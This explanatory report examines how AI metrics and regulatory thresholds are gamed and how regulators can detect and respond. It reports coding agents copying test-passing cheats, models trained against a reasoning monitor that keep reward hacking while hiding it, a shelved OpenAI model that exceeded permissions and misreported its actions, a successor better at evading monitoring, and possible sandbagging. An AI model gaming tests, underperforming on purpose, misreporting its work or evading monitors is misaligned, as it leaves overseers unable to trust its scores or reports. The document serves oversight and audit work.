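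Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was empty, 133 of 408 team agents (33%) cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. An examiner who tells a model what it needs to do to pass may therefore change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

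An accepted cheat seems to show other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Whether a cheat was labelled accepted or rejected affected copying even when the code was identical, which supports the idea that agents treat acceptance as permission. But many agents copied rejected cheats too, and since no honest solution could pass, a teammate's cheat was their only example of code that did. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough if agents can still see it in the record. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better before a cheat was accepted. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

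In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating did not always last. It lasted longer within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on their next problem, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record.

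The models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the differences between models may also depend on the setting. Each experiment used at most 20 programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show that cheating can spread quickly under these conditions, but they don't measure how often it starts in companies' own systems. A compliance test for agents that will work in teams should still let them see one another's graded work, and a system should accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

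### When the detector becomes a target

A developer who finds a good cheating detector will want to use it in training, penalising every attempt it flags. The detector's output then becomes part of the score, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. After the researchers added the monitor to the training reward and trained hard on it, models kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed it. Mazeika told IT Brew that this problem was mainly theoretical until recently.

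Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts and the detector catches 90. After training against the detector, the model cheats in 20 of 1,000 attempts and the detector catches 2. Cheating has fallen by four-fifths, but the detected rate has fallen much further, from 9% to 0.2%. Anyone who relies on the detector will believe that cheating has almost disappeared, when the true rate is 2%, ten times the detected rate.

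Developers can keep one detector out of training and use it only to measure the result. This protection weakens with use. A developer that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest detected rate of cheating has selected partly for cheating that the detector misses, even though it trained no version against that detector. A regulator should ask which detectors the developer used in training, which it used to choose between versions, and how often it consulted the one it held back.

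Reviewers can also estimate how much cheating the detector misses by reading a random sample of the attempts it did not flag. If they read 500 and find 9 cheats, the model is cheating in about 1.8% of unflagged attempts, and probably between 0.8% and 3.4%. Vaid's experiments included this check on a random tenth of unflagged submissions, though the readers were AI models. The method depends on readers who can recognise a cheat. CyberScoop reports that AISI can still detect cheating through a mix of manual review and AI monitoring, but that the institute warns this may not always be true.

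## Deciding whether a suspicious result is gaming

Every check for gaming wrongly flags some honest companies, and where gaming is rare, they can outnumber the gamers it catches. Suppose a regulator audits 200 firms, 10 of which are gaming the metric. A check catches 80% of the gamers and wrongly flags 5% of the other firms. On average it flags 8 gamers and 9.5 of the 190 honest firms, so the chance that a flag is right is

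8 / (8 + 9.5) = 46%.

The regulator can then run a second check, with the same rates, on the firms that the first one flagged. It flags 80% of the 8 gamers and 5% of the 9.5 honest firms, so the chance that a double flag is right is

6.4 / (6.4 + 0.475) = 93%.

Requiring both checks to flag gaming gives more certainty but misses nearly four of the ten gamers, while the first check alone misses two. These results depend on how common gaming is, which a regulator rarely knows.

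| Firms gaming, out of 200 | One flag is right | Two flags are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 72% |
| 10 | 46% | 93% |
| 40 | 80% | 98% |

The last column holds only if the two checks' errors are independent. Suppose half of the honest firms flagged by the first check have unusual customers, which also set off the second check. The second check then flags about five honest firms instead of 0.475, and a double flag is right only 56% of the time. If both checks use the same faulty spreadsheet, the second may add nothing. An inspector should therefore choose a second check that uses different evidence and could not fail for the same reason.

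### Retesting classrooms in Chicago

Chicago's public schools once used a second test to follow up statistical signs of possible cheating. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes a search for teachers and administrators who had altered pupils' answers or told pupils what to write. The scores helped decide which schools went on probation and which pupils had to attend summer school.

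The method first predicted each pupil's answers from past scores and background, then looked for four oddities in a class:

- blocks of identical answers
- answers that were unusually similar overall
- similarity concentrated on a few questions
- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

It combined these with a second clue, a large gain in scores that vanished the following year. Pupils keep at least part of what they learn, but they lose the benefit of altered answers when they move to an honest teacher's class.

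For most classes, odd answers and vanishing gains were largely unrelated, but vanishing gains became sharply more common among the classes with the oddest answers. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) uses this excess to estimate that cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms a year, close to the 5% of firms in the example above. Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* reports that the lowest-performing classrooms were the most sensitive. A flag is therefore more likely to be right where passing matters most.

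In spring 2002 the school system wanted to act before the next year's scores were available, so it used a retest. Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff gave a different version to 117 classes, 76 suspected and 41 for comparison, and guarded the answer sheets closely. The table gives average scores in points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. Not every class retook both subjects.

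| Type of class | Number | Reading: gain over the year | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain over the year | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Odd answers, no unusual gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | – | – |
| Normal answers, large gains | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
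| Random choice (subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The comparison classes make these results convincing. The staff told pupils that the retest would not affect them, so some may have tried less hard, and any class picked for a high score will tend to do a little worse next time. Both effects should also have lowered the scores of honest classes with large gains. In maths, those classes had gained almost as much as the most suspicious ones, but they lost 3.3 points on the retest while the suspicious classes lost 10.7. The 7.4-point difference, about half a year's learning, is hard to explain without cheating.

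The retests also showed which clues best predicted a fall in scores. The strongest was pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Classes in the top 1% on this measure lost about 10 points more than others. Identical blocks of answers predicted the fall poorly, even though they look damning. An AI regulator could likewise improve its checks by comparing past flags with what investigators later established.

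Jacob and Levitt's method selected classes partly for their large gains, so they expected its false alarms to fall mostly on classes whose large gains were real. Similarly, if auditors compare an AI model's performance with its declared compute, their false alarms will fall mostly on efficient developers.

The school system investigated 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a full year's progress, checking erasure marks and visiting the schools. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported that officials fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. Cheating may also have occurred in the other classes, since a fall in scores doesn't show who changed the answers.

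### The order of diagnosis

Suppose a health chatbot's rate of dangerously wrong answers must be below 5%. The rate falls from 8% to 3% shortly before the deadline, and a check flags the change. An inspector can work through four questions, starting with those that take the least effort to answer.

**Is the measurement sound?** The inspector confirms which version took the test, who graded it and whether anyone left cases out. If the test had only 200 questions, the 3% error rate may be luck, because a chatbot with a true error rate of 5.5% would give six or fewer wrong answers about 7% of the time.

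**Did the intended outcome improve too?** The inspector looks for evidence that doesn't count towards the score, such as doctors' reviews of real conversations. If dangerous advice has become rarer in those conversations too, at least part of the improvement is real. If the chatbot now refuses most questions about medicines, the score has improved but patients may be no safer.

An innocent explanation for a suspicious result is useful if it makes predictions that the inspector can check. For example, if the company says its scores improved because it replaced a faulty drug database, the drop in errors should be mainly on questions about drugs, and the company's records should show that it replaced the database before the scores improved.

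**Does the result survive a fresh test?** A fresh test is usually the most expensive check, and the earlier answers help the inspector decide what to test. Some decline is normal because a high score is usually partly luck, so the inspector should also retest some unflagged companies with similar scores, as Chicago did with its classes.

A result can pass a fresh test and still be gamed if the new test misses the same things as the old one. Chicago's retest could expose altered answers, but not a teacher who taught only the tested subjects. So the inspector has to check separately whether the metric's purpose was met.

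### Separating useful adaptation from gaming

Companies are supposed to respond to a metric, so a change in behaviour alone is not suspicious. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tries to define which responses count as gaming. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by sending only model updates to an organiser and keeping their data to themselves. The organiser therefore sees little of what participants do and has to reward them by measured results.

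Their definition compares two changes. Let ΔM be the change in the metric when one participant alters its behaviour, and ΔW the change in welfare, meaning how well the model serves the people it is for. The new behaviour is gaming if

ΔM > 0 and ΔW ≤ 0.

Suppose several hospitals train a model to read X-rays. If one hospital tailors its updates to the public benchmark, and this raises the benchmark score by 3 points but lowers accuracy on real patients by 1, the hospital is gaming the benchmark. If several hospitals share information about how to calibrate their scanners, and both the score and accuracy on real patients rise, the coordination is useful even though it also changes the metric.

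An inspector can apply this definition without evidence about motives, but would have to count an honest attempt that fails to help patients as gaming. An inspector using it would also not count behaviour that raises the metric by 10 points and welfare by a tenth of a point, although almost none of the apparent progress is real. An inspector should therefore report how much the metric and welfare each changed, as well as the verdict.

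Measuring welfare is the hard part, since the metric is used only because there is no direct measure. Kim and colleagues suggest using a simulator or internal testbed, where the organiser programs some participants to behave honestly and others to target the metric, then records how both the metric and welfare change. This can show how far a metric could move without any benefit to welfare, but not whether a particular participant has exploited it.

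### Repair or tuning: GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

A developer whose model fails a test is supposed to fix the model and test it again. A better second score could come from a real repair or from tuning the model to the test. OpenAI's recent models illustrate what evidence would distinguish the two. Nothing published about these models shows that OpenAI gamed its tests.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed its permissions and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to keep the same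 base model for later versions, look for the root cause of the behaviour, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

That plan is consistent with a real repair, but a developer tuning a model to the test could also use reinforcement learning. The best evidence would come from running the shelved model and its successor on both the original tests and new ones. In this invented example, the percentages are how often each model misreports its work.

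| Model | Original tests | New tests of the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Shelved model | 12% | 13% |
| Successor, if repaired | 3% | 4% |
| Successor, if tuned to the test | 3% | 12% |

Outsiders should write the new tests after training ends, and vary both the kind of task and the wording. Finding the root cause would also help. If OpenAI found, say, that its graders had rewarded confident reports of unfinished work, correcting the grading should also make the model more honest in tasks that the retraining didn't cover.

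Evidence from real work matters because a model may recognise even a new test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the earlier released model, includes outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research and a simulation based on the company's internal coding traffic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes closely monitoring a model while OpenAI's staff use it. Tuning the successor to pass a comparison of its reports with its logged actions during this use would be harder than tuning it to pass a fixed set of questions.

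OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much the new model improved on the shelved one.

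The result on obstacles is a reason to doubt that OpenAI has fully repaired the model's reporting. OpenAI published this unfavourable result itself, which one would not expect from a company that cared only about looking good. The increase in test recognition makes the favourable results weaker evidence, but it does not show that any of them is false.

The same post suggests possible sandbagging in the biology tests. OpenAI's tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Sandbagging could explain the disagreement, but so could differences between the tests. To investigate, an inspector would need to give both models the same tasks under the same conditions, then check whether the new model's scores rise when a high score has no consequences.

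### Matching the response to the evidence

When a result is flagged, a regulator can start with steps short of punishment that do little harm to an honest firm, then go further if the evidence of gaming gets stronger.

| Evidence so far | Response |
|---|---|
| One flag | Query: ask for an explanation and tell the firm to keep its records |
| No convincing explanation | Retest with new items, under the regulator's control |
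| A much larger fall on the retest than at comparable firms | Wider audit of the firm's other results and products |
| An established cause, after the firm has replied | Public finding, with a corrected result |
| Proof that the firm knew or was careless | Penalty |

If a query would warn a dishonest firm that could quickly alter its system or delete logs, the regulator should change the order and make unannounced queries first. A wider audit may add less than expected. In Chicago, odd answers in a class's other subjects were a much weaker predictor of a drop in its retest scores than odd answers in the retested subject.

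Penalties need the most certainty because they do the most damage when they are wrong. In the example of 200 firms, punishing every firm with one flag would hit nine or ten honest firms in each round of audits. Requiring two independent flags would reduce this to about one honest firm every two rounds. If a regulator considers it nine times as bad to punish an honest firm as to let a gamer go, it should punish only when the probability of gaming, *p*, satisfies

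*p* > 9 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 90%.

Two independent flags barely meet that standard. If the regulator considers the wrongful penalty 19 times as bad, the standard rises to 95% and two flags are no longer enough.

Penalties can also discourage useful behaviour that resembles gaming. Kim and colleagues argue that a safe range of penalties exists, strong enough to stop harmful gaming but too weak to stop useful cooperation. Their proof doesn't establish that such a range always exists. Suppose gaming earns a participant €10,000 and adds 0.5 to its expected number of flags, so the penalty must exceed €20,000 per flag to deter it. If sharing calibration data earns €1,000 and adds 0.1 flags, any penalty above €10,000 stops the sharing. No single penalty can then deter the gaming without also stopping the sharing, so the organiser needs a check that confuses the two behaviours less often.

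A regulator can protect the public before deciding whether anyone gamed the metric. If a chatbot may be missing heart attacks, an unreliable score is reason enough to suspend the chatbot's approval until it passes a sound test. Suspension costs an honest company money, so the retest should follow quickly.

### Intent and the right to reply

A result can be gamed without anyone at the company intending it, because the AI model may have found the shortcut during training. The regulator should correct the result whether or not the gaming was intended, since the score is equally misleading. A penalty for deception needs evidence of what people knew, such as a message about the test, a special version built for the auditor or a warning that managers ignored. Statistics alone seldom provide that evidence. At two or more Chicago schools, the retests suggested that school administrators were responsible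 rather than individual teachers, so firing the teachers based on the scores would have punished the wrong people.

The firm should be able to respond to the evidence before the regulator publishes a finding. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must share its preliminary findings with a provider and hear the provider's response before imposing a fine. For a fair hearing, the firm needs the disputed results, the method used to flag them and its known false alarm rate, and enough time to run its own analysis.

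Letting the firm examine the evidence can conflict with keeping test items private. The regulator can show the firm the disputed items and then retire them, or let an independent expert examine the full test on the firm's behalf. If the firm offers an explanation, the inspector should state, before running another test, what result would confirm or refute it, so that neither side can reinterpret the outcome to suit itself.

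When a regulator publishes a finding, it should include the firm's reply and state plainly whether it found gaming, deception or only an unreliable measurement. It should also record which flags had innocent causes. If follow-up clears 20 flagged firms out of the 200 in the example, the check is wrongly flagging at least 10% of honest firms instead of the assumed 5%, and a single flag is correct less than a third of the time.

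## Changing a metric or threshold that has stopped working

If investigations keep clearing the firms that a metric flags while harmful systems keep passing, the rule is probably at fault. A regulator can find out what has gone wrong by examining a few dozen systems closely. Suppose doctors review 40 health chatbots that all scored above a pass mark of 80, and judge ten of them unsafe. If the unsafe ones scored between 81 and 88 and the safe ones between 90 and 98, the test still works and the pass mark should rise to about 89. If safe and unsafe chatbots are mixed throughout the range, no pass mark can separate them, and the regulator has to change what it measures.

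| Change | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | The metric still ranks systems correctly, but the line is in the wrong place | Officials may have to move it again and again |
| Redefine the quantity | Something that matters doesn't count towards the total | Old and new figures are no longer comparable |
| Add a second metric | The metric misses one important part of the purpose | More tests, and more sound systems that fail one by chance |
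| Replace secret test items | Items have leaked, but the test measures the right thing | New items cost money and may be harder or easier |
| Replace the metric | Even honest scores no longer track the purpose | Companies and auditors have to start again |
| Return to a broad standard | People can easily get around every available measure | Decisions are slower and harder to predict |

Replacing leaked items is usually the least disruptive change, because companies still have to demonstrate the same ability. But the regulator should check the pass mark. If ten models that never saw the old items average 78% on them and 72% on the new ones, a pass mark of 80% on the old test corresponds to about 74% on the new one. Keeping the pass mark at 80% would unintentionally make the rule stricter.

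Changing a threshold can't fix a bad definition. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US Congress added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. The law's definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from hard drives, a court found that the law didn't cover it. The Act was obsolete less than six years after it passed, and changing the royalty wouldn't have fixed that.

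A broad standard avoids such gaps by stating the purpose directly. The Sherman Act, the basis of US antitrust law, makes contracts "in restraint of trade" illegal and leaves courts to work out what that covers. But vague wording can cover too much. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. Read literally, that makes it a crime to check social media at work when company policy forbids it. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's computer rules before courts narrowed the law.

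A regulator can also keep a precise metric and write its purpose into the law, so that courts and officials can interpret the metric in light of that purpose. There is little evidence on whether such clauses work. Mandatory reviews are another common remedy, but agencies often treat them as a formality.

### Supercomputers: seven limits in ten years

US officials kept moving the threshold for export limits on supercomputers after the metric itself had failed. The limits were meant to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. The government measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

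| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Compared with the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| 2000 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |

Raising the limit was reasonable at first. Foreign manufacturers were selling ever faster computers, so a strict limit reduced American companies' sales without keeping the machines from anyone. The metric still distinguished supercomputers from ordinary computers, and only the speed that separated them had risen.

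That changed in the late 1990s, when buyers could link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters. Ten machines of 12,000 MTOPS were each below the 1999 limit, but together they had a theoretical speed of 120,000 MTOPS, nearly ten times the limit. A real cluster is slower because its machines wait for data from one another, but the buyer can add more machines. A limit low enough to prevent this would have covered ordinary office computers, and raising the limit only released more powerful single machines.

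The government kept using MTOPS until 2006, when it switched to trillions of floating-point operations per second, weighted by type of processor. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* estimates that the controls had been badly misspecified for nearly seven years by then. Before raising a threshold again, a regulator should check whether a determined buyer could get the same capability using only products below it. If so, the regulator needs a different measure, or a rule about who is buying and for what purpose.

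### AI chips built to fit the limit

The first US limits on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded both a threshold for computing speed and a threshold for how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia made the A800 by keeping the A100's computing speed and cutting its connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It modified the H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

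Slower connections matter less than the figures suggest. Suppose a training run spends 80% of its time computing and 20% exchanging data. At two-thirds of the connection speed, the exchange takes 1.5 times as long, so the run takes

0.80 + (0.20 × 1.5) = 1.10

times as long as before. A company could make up for that by buying roughly 10% more chips.

On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department announced a rule that covered both modified chips. It dropped connection speed and measured total processing power and processing power per unit of chip area. The area measure makes it harder to avoid the limit by buying many small chips, which is how clusters had got around the supercomputer limits. The department waived the usual 30-day wait, and the restrictions on Nvidia's chips took effect within a week. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a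 limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

The response took a year, and by then Chinese developers had bought many of the chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s for its V3 model. Erben and colleagues cite V3 as a recent example of how better methods reduce the compute a model needs.

Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on inventory and orders it could no longer use. The government relented that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted case-by-case review of licence applications for chips of that class. In just over three years, officials had set a threshold,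 changed what it measured and partly returned to judging cases individually, though trade policy drove the last change at least as much as any fault in the metric.

Whether such a redesign is gaming as well as legal compliance depends on how much it reduces the capability the rule was meant to restrict. In the example above, the A800's connection speed fell by a third but its training speed fell by only about 9%, so the redesign did little to restrict training. The H20 is a harder case. It had about a seventh of the H100's computing speed, which made it much worse for training large models, but it had faster memory, which matters a great deal for running trained models. The H20 therefore largely served the purpose of slowing Chinese AI training but did little to limit the use of trained models. Officials need to have stated the rule's purpose before they can call such a chip gaming.

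Raimondo's warning was useful because a company that expects a quick ban has less to gain from designing just below the threshold. But quick bans also penalize companies that relied on the published threshold in good faith. Officials could reduce this harm by offering to assess a design before the company manufactures it.

### When repeated revision settles

Limits and chip designs kept changing in response to each other. Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for situations in which a prediction, or a rule based on one, changes the behaviour it was meant to predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2020, worked out when repeated revision is certain to settle. Their condition is

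ε × β / γ < 1.

Here ε is how far people's behaviour shifts when the rule moves by one unit. The rule's sensitivity to these shifts is β/γ, where β measures how strongly a change in behaviour pushes the rule-maker to revise, and γ measures how sharply the rule-maker's losses rise as the rule moves away from its best value. Revision settles if people's responses are weak enough given that sensitivity.

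Take a regulator who wants a pass mark equivalent to a true quality of 3, but knows that companies pad their scores. After each round, the regulator measures the average padding and adds it to 3 to get the next pass mark. Companies pad by a fixed share ε of the current mark, so

next mark = 3 + ε × current mark.

If the regulator minimises the squared error, β and γ are equal and the condition simplifies to ε < 1.

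| Revision | Mark if companies pad by 0.5 × the mark | Mark if companies pad by 1.2 × the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 6.60 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 10.92 |
| 3 | 5.63 | 16.10 |
| 4 | 5.81 | 22.32 |
| Eventually | 6.00 | Rises without limit |

In the middle column each revision is half the size of the one before, and in the last column each is 1.2 times the size of the one before. A regulator who sees the revisions growing should stop raising the mark and instead make padding harder, for example by using held-out test items. If that reduced ε from 1.2 to 0.2, the mark would settle at 3.75.

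A rule that has stopped changing isn't necessarily a good one. At a pass mark of 6, companies add 3 points of padding, so half of a passing score is padding. The regulator stops revising the rule only because it now estimates the padding accurately.

Revisions can also swing back and forth. Suppose an inspectorate divides its time between two tests according to where it last found gaming, and companies move their gaming to whichever test gets less attention. With 60% of inspections on the first test, only 38% of the gaming happens there. The inspectorate cuts the first test's share of inspections to 38%, and that test's share of the gaming rises to 64%. If companies keep responding this strongly, the swings grow. If the inspectorate moves only halfway to the new figure each time, the first test's share of inspections goes from 60% to 49% and then to 50.1%, and the swings disappear. Smaller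 steps don't help with the runaway pass mark, because each step still goes in the wrong direction.

The theorem assumes that people respond the same way every time and that nothing else changes. Technology does change, so a compute threshold may need regular revision even if no company tries to avoid it.

### Should the EU's threshold go up or down?

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to update the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which the Commission can do without a new law. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for an update. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since capable models can then stay below it, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, since more ordinary models then cross it.

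How a compute threshold should change depends on whether it is meant to identify the most advanced models or all models above a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the threshold would have to rise about fivefold a year to meet the first goal, but fall by two-thirds a year to meet the second.

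| Years from the start | Threshold that follows the frontier | Threshold that holds capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

After two years the thresholds differ by a factor of 225. A slower efficiency gain would narrow the gap, but the second threshold has to fall as long as there is any gain.

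The Act's wording favours a threshold that moves with the frontier, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The argument for holding the capability level constant is that a model able to help with a serious cyberattack doesn't become harmless when a better model appears. Erben and colleagues reply that it may become less dangerous, since society can adapt and defenders can use AI too. That is plausible for some dangers, but someone would have to check each one. Raising the compute threshold exempts older models whether or not society has adapted to them.

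Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would greatly reduce the number of models it covers. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and can't confidently rule out another 22. It gives a figure for 25 of the 33, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10²⁶. Most of the others, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. When developers disclose too little, it often estimates compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

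The relief would be short, because if training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 1.4 years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a similar pace.

| Threshold | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | Mid-2025 | 33 identified, 22 uncertain |
| 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 in alternative scenarios) |
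| 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | Over 200 (61 to 528) |

The comparison is rough because the first row is a count and the others are projections of notable models, but it suggests that by early 2027 a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover about as many models as 10²⁵ did in mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the present threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

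These numbers matter because evaluators have to examine the models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. If a thorough evaluation took four people three months, and the staff did nothing else, the unit could complete 36 a year. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A staff shortage is a practical reason to raise the threshold, but it isn't evidence that the models below it are safe. The Commission could also hire more evaluators or examine some models less thoroughly.

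Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. Frontier training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.2 between reviews, so the threshold would never be very out of date. They also suggest a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that this run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold would then be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of the 10²⁶ that Erben and colleagues recommend elsewhere.

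An automatic rule saves officials from having to act, but it makes every company's duties depend on one company's decision. If a single developer used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ and free all its rivals below that from their duties, even though their models hadn't changed. Erben and colleagues also propose basing the threshold on the trend across several leading models, which reduces this problem.

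The Commission has been cautious about changing the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. The amendments that took effect on 27 July kept it at 10²⁵ and, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, didn't suspend or postpone the existing duties for general-purpose models. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, defended the Act's ability to keep pace with AI and pointed to advice from the Commission's panel of 60 scientific experts. Arab48's account of her remarks, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), mentions no plan to change the threshold.

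### Test scores and user numbers as alternatives

The Commission could test for capability instead of estimating it from compute. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) combine scores on several benchmarks into one number. Like Ren and colleagues, they choose weights that capture as much of the difference between models as possible. In their example with four benchmarks, the weights are 2.60 for general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 3.27 for difficult science questions (GPQA-diamond), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval). The final score is the weighted sum minus 5.25.

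The regulator picks a reference model and uses its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustration, which gives a threshold of 0.99. A model that scores 70%, 50%, 70% and 90% on the four tests gets

1.82 + 1.64 + 1.61 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.60,

so it counts as having high-impact capabilities.

With this method, a regulator can recognise an efficient model that used little compute. The regulator still has to decide whether the threshold should follow the frontier, which means choosing between keeping GPT-4o as the reference and replacing it with a newer model. But a regulator who wants to hold capability constant can do so directly, without guessing how fast training methods are improving.

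The main danger is that companies will deliberately underperform. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would start with MMLU-Pro alone and exempt any model that scores below an illustrative 65%. The company in the example could then gain an exemption by lowering its MMLU-Pro score from 70% to 64%, even though its score on the full formula would still be 1.44, well above the threshold. To catch this, the regulator would have to run the full set of benchmarks on some of the exempted models, as with staged safety tests.

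Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage companies from deliberately scoring low, because customers see the same benchmarks and a low score makes a model look weak. They would also ban companies from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the regulator got a substantially better result using the company's stated method, the regulator's result would count. Reputation is a good deterrent only if the company has to report the same score to the regulator and the public. It also works poorly for a model that the company doesn't sell on its general ability.

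Benchmarks also age quickly, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest updating the tests and thresholds every six months. In 2025 they already thought the best models might have reached the ceiling on HumanEval. Another test they suggested is a subset of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in February 2026.

Paul Röttger, Dirk Hovy and their colleagues proposed a very different measure, the number of users, in another study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, they argue that even an unremarkable model can do widespread harm if millions of people get biased or misleading answers from it every day. Providers would report user numbers monthly. Those with only a few thousand would be exempt, while models with millions could face extra oversight. The Act already lists reach among the criteria for designating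 a model, so this wouldn't need a new legal basis. But it would cover more providers, and the regulator would need staff who understand misinformation and bias.

Companies can also game user numbers. If the threshold were 10 million users, a company with 12 million could split them evenly between two nearly identical models. The rule would have to count the users of closely related models together. It would also have to specify how to count people who use a model through another company's app, since a single business customer may serve a million people.

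| | Training compute | Capability score | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest reliable figure | Before or during training | After training | After release |
| What it misses | Capable models trained efficiently | Dangerous abilities outside the tests | Dangerous models with few users |
| Likely form of gaming | Moving work into compute that doesn't count | Underperforming on purpose | Splitting users between models |
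| Why it needs revision | Training runs grow and methods improve | Tests leak or become too easy | The market grows |

User numbers are a poor substitute for the compute threshold because they measure a different danger. A model with 500 expert users could help someone plan a serious attack, while one with 50 million users might only write routine emails. User numbers make more sense as an additional ground for oversight, with duties suited to widespread use, such as checks for bias.

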